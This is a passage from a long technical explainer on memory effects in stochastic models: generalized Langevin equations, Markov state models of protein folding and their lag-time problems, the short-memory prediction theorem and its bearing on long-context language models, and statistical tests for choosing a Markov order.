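The sum contains the memory. In each of its terms, an earlier value of $x$ affected $y$, $y$ kept a fraction $d$ of that effect at every step since, and $y$ now affects $x$. The weights $bc\,d^{\,m-1}$ form the memory kernel, which gives how strongly each past value of $x$ still affects the present. The final term depends on the starting value of $y$, which the observer does not know and has to treat as noise.

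In the 1960s Hazime Mori and Robert Zwanzig carried out this elimination for physical systems. As Tepper, Héry and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics*, recount, they started from the deterministic motion of every atom and projected it onto one chosen coordinate. The result is the generalized Langevin equation, whose usual form is

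$$m\ddot q(t)=-U'(q(t))-\int_0^t\Gamma(t-t')\,\dot q(t')\,dt'+F(t).$$

Here $q$ is the chosen coordinate, such as the share of a protein's folded-state contacts that are in place, and $m$ is its effective mass. The term $-U'(q)$ is the average force at that value of $q$. The integral is the friction force, which depends on earlier velocities through the kernel $\Gamma$. The random force $F$ comes from the unknown starting positions and velocities of all the other atoms.

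Friction and noise are linked because they have the same origin. Klimek, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical friction memory leads to subdiffusive configurational dynamics of fast-folding proteins*, use the relation $\langle F(t)F(0)\rangle=k_BT\,\Gamma(t)$, where the brackets denote an average and $k_BT$ is the thermal energy. They note that this relation is exact when $U$ is the potential of a spring and approximate for other potentials.

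### When a first-order model is enough

If $d$ is small, the kernel in the two-variable example fades within a step or two. If $x$ also changes little over that time, the past values in the sum are all close to $x_t$, so the sum is about a constant times $x_t$. Adding this constant to $a$ gives a first-order equation. For the Langevin equation, a kernel much shorter than the time over which the velocity changes acts like ordinary friction, with a coefficient equal to the area under $\Gamma$. *Relative Entropy Revivals Caused by Memory-Induced Loss of Divisibility* (2026) describes the same limit for probabilities that evolve with an exponentially fading kernel.

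Physicists call it timescale separation when the hidden variables settle much faster than the visible ones move. A modeller can then ignore the kernel's shape but still has to include its total effect in the friction or the transition probabilities.

Strong separation is not always necessary. Meyer and Brandner (2025), in *Weak-Memory Dynamics in Discrete Time*, prove that a first-order model can become accurate after a short transient even when the hidden and visible timescales are similar. The two-variable example shows how. With $a=0.9$, $d=0.5$, $bc=-0.03$, $x_0=1$ and $y_0=0$, the exact solution is

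$$x_t=1.5\times0.8^t-0.5\times0.6^t.$$

The second term decays faster, after which $x$ shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. A first-order model with that factor, started from 1.5 instead of 1, predicts 0.161 at step 10, while the exact value is 0.158. Deleting the kernel and keeping $a=0.9$ gives 0.349. The first prediction is closer because both the multiplier and the starting value were adjusted for the memory the model leaves out.

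In the theorem, any visible pattern would keep at least a fraction $v$ of its size per step without the kernel, and the kernel's size at step $n$ is at most $Mk^{n-1}$. When $v+k<2$, a unique first-order model of this kind exists if $k<v$ and $M<(v-k)^2/4$. The example meets this condition, since 0.03 is less than 0.04. If $bc$ were $-0.05$, the example would not meet the condition, and $x$ would oscillate as it decayed, which no single multiplier can reproduce.

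Meyer and Brandner apply the theorem to a device that pumps charge through two quantum dots, tiny islands that can each hold a charge. The device can be empty, have its left dot occupied or have its right dot occupied. A meter that measures only total charge merges the two occupied states, which gives the three-state cycle with A and B merged. If a charge is equally likely to end up in either dot when the dots exchange it, the kernel vanishes, as it did in the coin-toss example. Otherwise, the theorem applies only if the chances of taking in and ejecting a charge are small enough.

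A longer time step does not solve the problem for the cycle with random waits. The effect on the future of being in A rather than B shrinks by about 15% per step, and so does the effect of being in M rather than C. By the time the hidden position no longer matters, the visible state is also of little use for predicting the future.

### Building a Markov state model of a molecule

Markov state models apply timescale separation to molecular simulations. Chemists simulate a molecule by repeatedly computing the forces on every atom and updating the atoms' positions in time steps of a few femtoseconds. This produces a record of millions of configurations, which a Markov state model condenses into a transition table.

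Sartore, Teichmann and Stock (2024), in *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics*, work through the procedure for HP35, a fragment of the protein villin. In their record of about 300 microseconds, the fragment folds about 30 times. They describe each configuration by 42 distances between parts of the molecule and compress these to five numbers. They cluster the configurations into 547 microstates, then merge these into 12 macrostates that the molecule seldom leaves. They choose a lag time $\tau$, here 10 nanoseconds, and count how often the molecule moves from each state to each other state, or stays where it is, over that time. Dividing each count by the total for its starting state gives the transition matrix $T(\tau)$.

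Multiplying the matrix by itself then forecasts behavior at times far beyond $\tau$, so short simulations can in principle predict slow processes. Sartore and colleagues tested this by cutting their record into 10,000 pieces of 30 nanoseconds each. Although folding takes about two microseconds, the pieces gave nearly the same model as the full record. But that record already contained folding and unfolding, so the pieces started from all the configurations the model needed. A researcher with only short simulations would have to find those configurations first.

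Two checks are standard. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the transition matrix corresponds to a pattern that shrinks by the factor $\lambda$ per lag, and its implied timescale is

$$t=-\frac{\tau}{\ln\lambda(\tau)},$$

the time in which the pattern shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. In a Markov chain, doubling the lag squares $\lambda$ and leaves $t$ unchanged. Researchers therefore plot the implied timescales against the lag and look for the point where the curves level off.

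The Chapman–Kolmogorov test compares $T(\tau)^m$ with the matrix $T(m\tau)$ estimated by counting transitions directly over the longer interval. Passing the test supports the model's forecasts of how many molecules will be in each state, but not everything the model implies about their paths. Sartore and colleagues point out that a process can satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation without being Markov, as Feller's process does. A 2026 study of lithium transport, *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields*, therefore overstates what the test shows when it calls it "the rigorous quantitative validation" of a model.

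### The conflict over the lag time

A longer lag helps because the molecule has time to move around within its state. Zuckerman (2015), in *Everything is Markovian; nothing is Markovian*, describes a particle diffusing along a line divided into bins. A particle that has just passed from bin 2 to bin 3 is still near their shared boundary, so it is more likely to return to bin 2 than to reach bin 4. Once it has wandered across bin 3, the side it entered from no longer affects which bin it moves to next.

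Sartore and colleagues use a small model in which one can calculate how long this takes. Four microstates stand in a row. At each step, a molecule hops between 1 and 2, or between 3 and 4, with probability $k$, and crosses the middle between 2 and 3 with probability $h$. The macrostates are the left half and the right half. With $h=0.1$, counting transitions between the halves gives these estimates of the slowest timescale:

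| Lag (steps) | Slow mixing within halves ($k=0.1$) | Fast mixing within halves ($k=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 15.7 | 10.6 |
| True value | 16.6 | 10.6 |

The short-lag estimates are too low because a molecule that has just crossed the middle is likely to cross back, while the model treats it like any other molecule in that half. With fast mixing, a lag of five steps reduces the error to 2%. With slow mixing, the estimate is still 12% too low at a lag of 20 steps, which is longer than the timescale the analyst wants to measure.

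The main difficulty in choosing a lag is that it must be long enough that the molecule's starting position within a state no longer helps predict its next state, but short enough to resolve the motion of interest. For some molecules, no lag meets both requirements.

*Identifying and correcting non-Markov states in peptide conformational dynamics* (Nerukh, Jensen and Glen, 2010) tested how long the time step must be for a four-amino-acid peptide to behave as a Markov process. The researchers simulated the peptide in water for 500 nanoseconds, saved its shape every 0.5 picoseconds, and sorted the shapes into five conformations by backbone angles. They then looked for causal states, which are groups of pasts that give the same predictions. At a lag of 50 picoseconds there were five, one for each conformation, so the present conformation was enough to predict the next one. At 30 to 40 picoseconds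 there was a sixth, made up of the moments when the molecule was in conformation 4 and had been in conformation 5 one step earlier. These moments were about a fifth of its time in conformation 4.

The backbone angles did not distinguish these moments from the rest of conformation 4, so redrawing the boundaries between conformations would not have helped. Nerukh and colleagues suggest that the difference might lie in the side chains, the ends of the molecule or the surrounding water. They split conformation 4 in two according to where the molecule had come from, which makes the shorter lag usable.

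A time step of 50 picoseconds would have missed many visits to conformations 2, 4 and 5, which last only 25, 10 and 13 picoseconds on average and so often begin and end between two observations. A molecule in conformation 4 has a 0.55 probability of being there 50 picoseconds later, but if stays were exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 picoseconds, fewer than 1% would last that long. This suggests that the molecule often leaves and quickly returns.

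A similar problem affects estimates of how long a drug stays attached to its target. *Enhanced-Sampling Simulations for the Estimation of Ligand Binding Kinetics*, a 2022 review, warns that the lag should be shorter than the time a drug takes to bind, because otherwise the model overestimates how long the drug stays attached. A drug that detaches and reattaches within one lag appears never to have left. Estimating continuous rates instead of transition probabilities avoids choosing such a lag, but estimates from different methods can differ tenfold.

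*What Markov State Models Can and Cannot Do* (2021) compared well-validated models of protein folding with the simulations they were built from. The models accurately reproduced correlations that decay more slowly than the lag. They gave reliable routes and first-passage times (the times taken to get from one state to another) only if each state typically lasted longer than the lag. At a lag of 50 picoseconds, three of the peptide's five conformations would not meet that requirement. Models that also included some of the molecule's history did better, even with short-lived states.

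*Simultaneous coherent structure coloring facilitates interpretable clustering of scientific data* gives tens of nanoseconds as a typical lag for protein folding, which often takes much longer than that. In *Spectral Map for Slow Collective Variables, Markovian Dynamics, and Transition State Ensembles*, estimates for the small protein FiP35 levelled off at a lag of about 0.1 microseconds, while folding took about 6 microseconds and unfolding about 13. But *Probing the Nanosecond Dynamics of a Designed Three-Stranded Beta-Sheet* (2009) tested lags from 8 to 240 nanoseconds on another molecule and found no clear gap between fast and slow motions at any of them.

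### Correcting the memory that remains

When no lag is satisfactory, the modeller can keep a short lag and correct for the memory. Sartore and colleagues compare four ways of making this correction.

The first uses the microstates, which need a shorter lag than the macrostates because each covers a narrower range of shapes. Gerhard Hummer and Attila Szabo's formula uses the microstate matrix to derive a macrostate matrix that is accurate at long times. Another option, which Sartore and colleagues call the microstate-based method, is to run the microstate chain and add up the probabilities within each macrostate only at the end. This gives exact macrostate probabilities if the microstates are Markov, but it doesn't produce a single small transition matrix.

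A quasi-Markov state model estimates the kernel $K$ in Zwanzig's equation for the state probabilities,

$$\frac{dP(t)}{dt}=\int_0^t K(t')\,P(t-t')\,dt',$$

from short-time data, sets it to zero beyond a cut-off, and uses the equation to forecast longer times. The remaining option is a hybrid. It uses directly counted transition probabilities for as long as the data allow and switches to a Markov model with a long lag after that.

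In the four-microstate model with $h=0.5$ and $k=0.1$, where crossing the middle is much easier than moving within a half, plain counting over one step underestimated the slowest timescale by 87%. Hummer and Szabo's formula reduced the error to 40% and the quasi-Markov model to 27%, while the microstate-based method closely matched the true value. Plain counting worked better for HP35, where a 10-nanosecond step was already enough to follow the populations of most of the 12 macrostates closely. A hybrid that used direct counts up to 100 nanoseconds matched nearly all of them very accurately. The microstate-based method still made errors for HP35. It would be exact if the microstates were Markov, so some of the memory must have come from the 547 microstates themselves and not from merging them.

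A simpler correction, called coring, ignores brief crossings. It counts a transition only if the molecule reaches the core of the new state or stays in that state for a minimum time.

Other researchers follow folding along a single coordinate and represent memory as friction that depends on past motion. Klimek and colleagues extracted friction kernels from simulations of three fast-folding proteins and a short chain of nine alanines. Sums of three to five exponentials fitted the kernels well, with each memory time on average 9 to 21 times longer than the one before. Over intermediate times, the mean squared distance along the coordinate grew roughly as the square root of time or more slowly, whereas in ordinary free diffusion it grows in proportion to time. Only the models with memory reproduced this slower growth.

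Klimek and colleagues also tested a memoryless model whose friction could vary along the coordinate. They fitted it to the unfolding times of the protein λ-repressor, but it still got the folding times wrong for all but the longest passages. Memoryless models worked only on timescales beyond the longest memory time.

Tepper and colleagues allowed the kernel to change as a protein folds. In six proteins they found a fast memory of about 300 picoseconds and a slower one of between 1.4 and 54 nanoseconds, with friction generally strongest in the compact folded state. Compared with a fixed kernel, the changing kernel gave clearly better first-passage times for three proteins, similar ones for two and slightly worse ones for λ-repressor. These comparisons use the same simulations that supplied the kernels, so they test how well a few functions can summarise known motion, not how well those functions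 predict the motion of a new molecule.

To simulate their equations, both groups turn each exponential in the kernel back into an extra variable, reversing the elimination of $y$ above. The corrected model is therefore a Markov process again, with a few hidden variables instead of thousands of atoms.

### A rotating point

Engineers meet the same problem when they check the safety of autonomous systems. They often divide a continuous range of states into cells and analyse a finite Markov chain, called an abstraction, on those cells. Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*, illustrate this problem using a point that moves around a circle by 90 degrees plus a random extra of up to 18 degrees at each step.

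Suppose one cell covers a quarter of the circle and another covers the rest. A point that has just left the small cell needs at least two more steps to return. The point spends a quarter of its time in the small cell and always leaves at the next step. To match this behavior, a first-order chain must move the point from the large cell to the small one with probability 1/3 per step. It therefore gives a point that has just left the small cell a 1/3 probability of returning at the next step, when the true probability is zero.

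A longer time step helps little here. The random extra turn is so small that the effect of the starting angle takes about 240 steps to shrink by a factor of $e$, during which the point goes around about 67 times. Including the previous cell in the state rules out the impossible return immediately.

Banse and colleagues experimented on a different system, in which two coordinates decay slowly towards zero under random disturbances. With 25 cells, conditioning on the two or three most recent cells instead of one brought the forecasts closer to the true distribution for most of the 100 steps they examined. They then compared a 729-cell model that conditions on one cell with an 81-cell model that conditions on two. Both models need 531,441 transition probabilities, but the 81-cell model was more accurate.

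That comparison favours memory over finer cells, but they estimated both tables from a single run of 100,000 steps, fewer than the number of entries. Some of the advantage may therefore come from how scarce data affects each table. Their theory also gives an upper bound on the error, measured as total variation distance, but the bound is often above 1, the largest possible distance, and is then uninformative.

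## How much prediction suffers when the past is cut off

A model that uses only recent observations predicts less accurately when older ones also matter. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves a general limit on this loss of accuracy. If the past and future of a process share at most $I$ bits of mutual information, the average loss of the best Markov model of order $k$ is at most $I/k$ bits per step higher than that of a forecaster who knows the true process and its entire past. About $I/\varepsilon$ recent observations are enough to keep this excess loss to $\varepsilon$ bits per step.

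### The proof

The proof uses the chain rule of mutual information. What the past tells us about two future observations is what it tells us about the first, plus what it adds about the second once we have seen the first. For a past that ends just before $X_1$ and the next $k$ observations, this gives

$$I(\text{past};X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}I(\text{past};X_j\mid X_1,\dots,X_{j-1}).$$

Take a stationary process, and let $L_k$ be the average loss of the best order-$k$ model.

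1. Each term is a conditional mutual information, which, as before, is the average loss from ignoring part of the past. The $j$-th term is the loss of a forecaster who has forgotten everything before $X_1$ and predicts $X_j$ from the $j-1$ observations since.
2. An order-$k$ model remembers all of those observations and at least one more, so it loses no more than this forecaster. Each of the $k$ terms is at least $L_k$.
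3. The left-hand side is at most $I$, because the next $k$ observations are only part of the future. Hence $kL_k\le I$.

If the process is not stationary, the same inequality holds on average over all starting times.

In the proof, whenever the forgotten past would have improved a forecast, the next observation provides information about that past, and the window then contains that observation. The observations can provide at most $I$ bits about the past in total, so forgetting it cannot keep making forecasts much worse.

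For a stationary process the $j$-th term is exactly $L_{j-1}$. Letting the sum run forever gives

$$I=L_0+L_1+L_2+\cdots$$

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* calls this total the excess entropy, and *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (2008) describes it as "the cost of amnesia". For the even process, the losses add up to 0.918 bits. Since the losses never increase with $k$, the first $k+1$ of them are all at least $L_k$, which tightens the bound to $I/(k+1)$. For the even process at order 10, this bound is 0.083 bits, ten times the true loss. The bound is typically loose for long windows because, when $I$ is finite, $L_k$ must eventually fall below any fixed multiple of $1/k$. Otherwise the losses would add up to infinity.

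### Sixteen hidden states

In a hidden Markov model with 16 hidden states, past and future observations share information only through the present hidden state, which carries at most $\log_2 16=4$ bits. Their mutual information $I$ is therefore at most 4 bits, and 40 observations are enough for an average loss of at most 0.1 bits. This result does not depend on the mixing time, so it holds even if the hidden state changes once in a million steps or never.

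Sharan and colleagues use the example of a chain that repeats a fixed string. For instance, 16 states could follow each other in a loop and emit 0000100110101111. This chain never mixes, but every block of four symbols occurs exactly once per loop, so four observations reveal the position and make every later forecast perfect. Every block of three occurs twice, once before a 0 and once before a 1, so a window of three predicts the next symbol no better than a coin toss and loses a full bit. All shorter windows lose a full bit too. The losses at orders 0 to 3 add up to the 4 bits of mutual information $I$ between past and future, and at order $k = 3$ the loss equals the bound $I/(k+1)$.

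A loss of 0.1 bits is not negligible. Under Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation distance in terms of KL divergence, the forecast could misjudge an event's probability by up to 19 percentage points on average.

Perfect forecasting can require much more memory than $I$. Sharan and colleagues cite cases in which any summary of the past that keeps all its information about the future must be exponentially longer than $I$. A short window is enough for their theorem only because the theorem allows some error.

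### What the window costs in data

A naive table for 40 binary observations has $2^{40}$ rows, or about 1.1 trillion. The hidden Markov model that produced the data has 256 free parameters, 240 for its transitions and 16 for its signals.

Sharan and colleagues prove that counting what followed each window works for hidden Markov models, given one long enough sequence. With $n$ hidden states, $m$ symbols and a target average loss of $\varepsilon$, the required length is $m$ raised to a power proportional to $(\log n)/\varepsilon$. They also prove two lower bounds, one of which is that for some hidden Markov models, no forecaster who sees only the latest $c(\log n)/\varepsilon$ observations, where $c$ is a fixed constant, can bring the average loss below $\varepsilon$. The window therefore cannot be much shorter in general.

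The second lower bound is on how much data a forecaster needs. With unlimited computing time, a forecaster could learn the hidden model from a number of observations roughly proportional to the model's number of parameters. But for some families of models with large alphabets, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $m$ needs about as much data as the naive table. This result assumes that no efficient algorithm can reliably certify that a random list of logical constraints is far from satisfiable. For small alphabets, a similar result assumes that it is hard to find which bits determine a parity (whether their sum is odd or even) when some of the reported parities are wrong. Both constructions fail if a little noise corrupts the observations, so Sharan and colleagues suggest that sequences that remain predictable under such noise may take far less data to forecast.

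Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, found that for hidden Markov models of fixed size, the lowest achievable worst-case KL error after $N$ observations is proportional to $(\log N)/N$. The Markov approximation had given only $1/\log N$, because $N$ observations are enough to estimate a transition table only up to an order of about $\log N$. Going from a million observations to a trillion halves $1/\log N$ but divides $(\log N)/N$ by 500,000.

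Their method uses the whole past, averaging forecasts over all possible sequences of hidden states and weighting each by how well it would compress the data. With $n$ hidden states and $m$ symbols, its running time is $N$ raised to a power proportional to $n^2+nm$, and $n^2+nm$ is 288 for 16 states and two symbols. For larger models, Han and colleagues return to a Markov approximation of order about $\log N$. Under cryptographic assumptions, once the number of hidden states grows slightly faster than $\log N$, no polynomial-time method for binary observations can improve on that approximation's error by more than a factor of about $\log\log N$. A short window is thus a poor choice for a small hidden Markov model, but for a large one it is close to the best choice that can be computed in a practical amount of time.

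### What an average can hide

The theorem limits the average loss, but a model can still make rare, large errors. Suppose that one word in a hundred depends on something outside the window, such as a character's name from an earlier chapter, and that the model loses 5 bits on each of these words. They add only 0.05 bits per word to the average loss. Sharan and colleagues suggest reading their theorem as a negative result for tasks like understanding a story, since a model that ignores long-range structure can still have a low average error.

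*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports several studies in which language models' perplexity on long texts did not track how well the models understood those texts. Perplexity, the usual measure of prediction, is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, or roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. A measure called LongPPL, which counts only the tokens (words or pieces of words) that depend on distant context, did track understanding. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains how to find these tokens by having a reference model predict each token twice, once from the full text and once from only a nearby chunk. The measure keeps the tokens that are clearly easier to predict from the full text, except those that are still hard to predict.

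### Errors along a simulated path

When a model generates a path of $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the distributions of true paths and model paths is the sum of the one-step losses, which is $TL_k$ if the model starts from the correct distribution. At 0.1 bits per step, the divergence reaches 10 bits after 100 steps. After 28 steps, Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on the error in the probability of an event that depends on the whole path.

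However long a simulation runs, the best order-$k$ model of a stationary process reproduces the frequency of every block of $k+1$ consecutive observations. That is why the first-order fit to the three-state cycle matched the share of time in each state but not the distribution of return times.

A model with a small one-step loss can still produce useless simulations. For example, a model might match the true process except that, at each step, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of switching permanently to nonsense. Its loss on real data would be only 0.0014 bits per step, but 63% of its simulated paths would have failed after a thousand steps. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, measured a milder drift in OpenAI's GPT-2. The model's perplexity on real text was 23.7, but the text it generated had an uncertainty equivalent to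 a perplexity of 61.2. They reduced this drift in another model by adding one parameter that discouraged words likely to make the following word harder to predict.

Fitting a model can add further error if no available model matches the true process. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of fitting a Markov model to behavior that depends on the full history. If the true process is among the available models, training on next-token loss gives an error over whole sequences that need not grow with their length. Otherwise, training can select a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length. Error here is squared Hellinger distance, which, unlike KL divergence, cannot become infinite.

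In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in a model with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose each sequence has 10,000 binary tokens. One sequence in 10,000 is all 1s, and the others are fair coin tosses. The model is given the kind of sequence but must use the same $\theta$ for both kinds. It predicts a 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ in the rare sequences and $\sigma(\theta/100)$ in the common ones, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.

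With $\theta=0$, the model predicts the common sequences perfectly. But each rare sequence contributes 10,000 badly predicted tokens to the loss, so training leads to $\theta=1$. The common sequences then contain 50.25% ones instead of 50%. The difference is tiny for one token, but over a whole sequence it raises the total variation distance from at most 0.0001 to about 0.2.

Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any training objective that sums per-token losses can have this problem. A different estimator avoids it but is impractical to compute. For a class of models with binary tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor to the square root of the length. They also proved that, if some NP problems have no efficient randomised algorithm, no efficient algorithm required to return a model from the class can do better in general.

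### Is the shared information bounded in text?

An n-gram model predicts each letter or word from the $n-1$ before it, so it is a Markov model of order $n-1$. In 1948 Claude Shannon used such models to generate random text that looked more like English as $n$ grew. In 1951 he asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and found that their uncertainty seemed to level off after about 100 letters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, recount that Wolfgang Hilberg later interpreted the same data as showing that uncertainty falls toward zero in proportion to one over the square root of the context length. If he was right, the losses $L_0+L_1+L_2+\cdots$ have no finite sum, and the theorem gives no bound for text of unlimited length.

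Language models now allow measurements over much longer contexts. Scheibner and colleagues found that the average loss on web pages and Wikipedia kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, while on poetry it seemed to level off. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) used four models to measure how much a stretch of text helps predict the next stretch of equal length. In books and scientific papers, this information grew as a power of the length, with an exponent between 0.56 and 0.66, and showed no sign of levelling off in documents of up to about 131,000 tokens.

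Lufkin and colleagues also measured how much each doubling of the context improved prediction. The gain fell roughly as the context length raised to a power between −0.27 and −0.38. At a power of −0.3, each doubling gains 81% as much as the one before. If this continued indefinitely, halving the remaining loss would take about ten times the context, whereas in the theorem doubling the window halves the bound. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2025), a blog post about the theorem, says that language models' loss seems to fall as one over the context length. That is much faster than Lufkin and colleagues measured, but even a decline that fast would make $I$ infinite if it continued forever.

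These measurements depend on the models used. A model may predict unusually badly from a short fragment, which would exaggerate the value of a longer context. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate need not equal or bound the true mutual information. But all four models gave similar curves. Shuffling distant chunks of the past also reduced the information it provided, so the models were using more than the nearby text and the overall mix of words. The pattern does not extend to computer code, where the gain from doubling the context stayed flat up to about a kilobyte, or to formal mathematical proofs, where it peaked at a few hundred bytes.

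Mutual information between two distant characters is weaker evidence, because it doesn't measure how much distant text improves a prediction already based on nearby text. Scheibner and colleagues found that in web pages it falls by only about a quarter when the distance grows tenfold, and *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports 0.1 to 0.5 bits between symbols 512 places apart. But a first-order chain can have even stronger long-range correlations. *L$^2$M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that repeats its first token forever. Any token in it determines all the others, however far away, but the latest token is enough to predict the next one perfectly.

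Distant text may help because it reveals something about the whole document, such as its topic or style, much as earlier tosses revealed which of two coins we had picked. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow fall in loss to remaining uncertainty about a text's effective grammar. A reader could then keep a running belief about the grammar instead of the distant text, but that belief would still have to become more detailed as the text grew. Lufkin and colleagues cite earlier work by Bialek and others showing that shared information grows only logarithmically when the source has finitely many parameters. Lufkin and colleagues measured faster growth than this.

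### N-gram models with trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built an n-gram model on 5 trillion tokens with no upper limit on $n$. To predict the next token, the model finds the longest ending of the text so far that also occurs in its data and counts what followed. This is a variable-length context, like those in the context trees described earlier. The model searches a sorted index of every position in the data instead of storing a table. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens, while a table for $n=5$ alone would take 28 terabytes.

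In a test using 360 billion tokens of data, the unlimited model assigned the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. That share rose above 75% when the model could match at least 15 preceding tokens. But the median match was only six tokens, because longer passages seldom recur even in a collection of that size. Counting therefore cannot capture most of the long-range information that Lufkin and colleagues measured.

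Combining predictions based on long matches with those of neural models reduced the neural models' perplexity by up to 73%. The unlimited-context model cannot be scored by perplexity on its own, because it gives zero probability to any continuation that never follows the matched text in its data.

A neural language model with a fixed context window is also a finite-order Markov model, with an order of thousands of tokens or more. It avoids an enormous table of transition probabilities by computing every forecast from the same parameters, so training on one passage can improve its predictions for others, even if none of them recur.

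### How large the state must grow

If the information shared by the two halves of a text grows with the text's length, a model that captures all of it needs a state that grows too. Chen and colleagues prove this using the fact that processing data cannot create information. The model can use the first half to predict the second only through its stored state and the latest token, so the state must be large enough to hold all the information the halves share.

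Transformers, the usual design for language models, store data for every earlier token, so their state grows in proportion to the text. State-space models such as Mamba compress the past into a state of fixed size, which must eventually become too small if the amount of information needed from the past keeps growing. Chen and colleagues compared the two designs on 4,096-token sequences from books. A GPT-2 transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted about equally well early in a sequence, but the transformer predicted better later on. A Mamba model with 790 million parameters initially predicted better than a transformer less than half its size, but lost that lead by the end of the sequence.

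These results agree with the theorem in direction, but limited state size probably does not explain them. Half of a 4,096-token sequence contains at most about 33,000 bits, even if every token is chosen independently from a vocabulary of 50,000. About 2,000 16-bit numbers could store that, and even the smallest Mamba model's state is far larger. At this length, the difficulty is more likely in learning what to keep.

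## Testing data for memory and choosing how much to keep

A test of the Markov property checks whether earlier observations improve predictions once the present state is known. In a finite record, they almost always appear to, even when the process has no memory. In a series of fair coin tosses, for example, the share of heads after two heads will differ a little from the share after a tail and then a head, and a model with a longer memory can fit that chance difference. A test therefore has to compare the improvement with what chance alone would produce.

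### A test on 150 days of weather

In the second-order climate from earlier, tomorrow's weather depends on yesterday's as well as today's. Suppose an analyst who does not know this has counted what followed each pair of consecutive days. For simplicity, the observed proportions match the true probabilities exactly.

| Yesterday, today | Rain tomorrow | Dry tomorrow | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
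| Wet, wet | 21 | 9 | 0.70 |
| Dry, wet | 9 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Wet, dry | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Dry, dry | 12 | 68 | 0.15 |

In a first-order model, the chance of rain is 0.6 after a wet day and 0.2 after a dry one, regardless of the weather the day before. The model predicts rain after 18 of the 30 wet–wet pairs and 4 of the 20 wet–dry pairs, but in the record it rained after 21 and 8 of them, respectively.

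The likelihood-ratio test combines these discrepancies into one number. A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the whole record, and the test statistic is

$$G=2\ln\frac{\text{likelihood at order 2}}{\text{likelihood at order 1}}=2\sum n\ln\frac{n}{e},$$

where $n$ is the count in a cell of the table and $e$ is the count that the first-order model expects there. For this table $G$ is 8.65. If the first-order model were true, $G$ would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters, here two. Such a variable exceeds 8.65 with probability 0.013, so at the usual 5% threshold the analyst rejects the first-order model. Because the test uses three days at a time, it can also detect memory that the Chapman–Kolmogorov test misses, as in Feller's process.

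Dividing $G$ by $2N\ln 2$, where $N$ is the number of predictions, gives the estimated conditional mutual information between yesterday and tomorrow. Here it is 0.042 bits per day.

Rejecting order 1 does not settle which order to use, and testing many pairs of orders makes a false alarm more likely. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) instead give every order a score, and the analyst picks the lowest. With $L$ for the likelihood and $p$ for the number of parameters,

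$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln L+2p,\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ln L+p\ln N.$$

The scores below leave out a constant that is the same for every order.

| Order | Parameters | Misfit compared with order 2 | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 8.7 | 12.7 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

AIC is lowest at order 2 and BIC at order 1, because AIC adds 2 per parameter while BIC, for a record of this length, adds 5.0. If the proportions stayed the same, BIC would also be lowest at order 2 after about 180 days.

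*Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (Singer, Helic and colleagues, 2014) reviews the theory behind this choice. AIC can overestimate the order no matter how long the record is. BIC finds the true order given enough data, but does poorly on small samples. The paper suggests that AIC may suit prediction and BIC explanation. The even process has no finite order, so both criteria would select longer and longer windows as the record grew.

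A more direct method is held-out prediction, which means fitting a model of each order to part of the record and scoring its predictions on the rest. Parameters that fitted only chance patterns make these predictions worse. Transitions that never occurred in the first part need a small positive probability to keep the loss finite. For long records, held-out prediction tends to agree with AIC. A Bayesian comparison uses the whole record but averages the likelihood over all possible transition probabilities instead of maximising it. This penalises a model that fits well only if its many parameters have just the right values.

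### Clicks on websites

PageRank treats a web user as a first-order Markov chain. Chierichetti and colleagues tested this assumption on data from several web settings in *Are web users really Markovian?* (2012) and concluded that users are not Markovian. Singer and colleagues objected that the earlier study had compared likelihoods without allowing for the extra parameters of longer memory. They generated clicks completely at random among 26 states and found that the likelihood still rose with every increase in order. But Chierichetti and colleagues describe their method as "statistical order estimation tests", so the objection may not apply to everything they did.

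Singer and colleagues then applied several methods to three data sets. Two come from Wikigame and Wikispeedia, games in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The third records one day of ordinary browsing on the news site MSNBC.

| Data | States | Page views | AIC | BIC | Bayesian | Held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikigame, articles | 360,417 | 10.8 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
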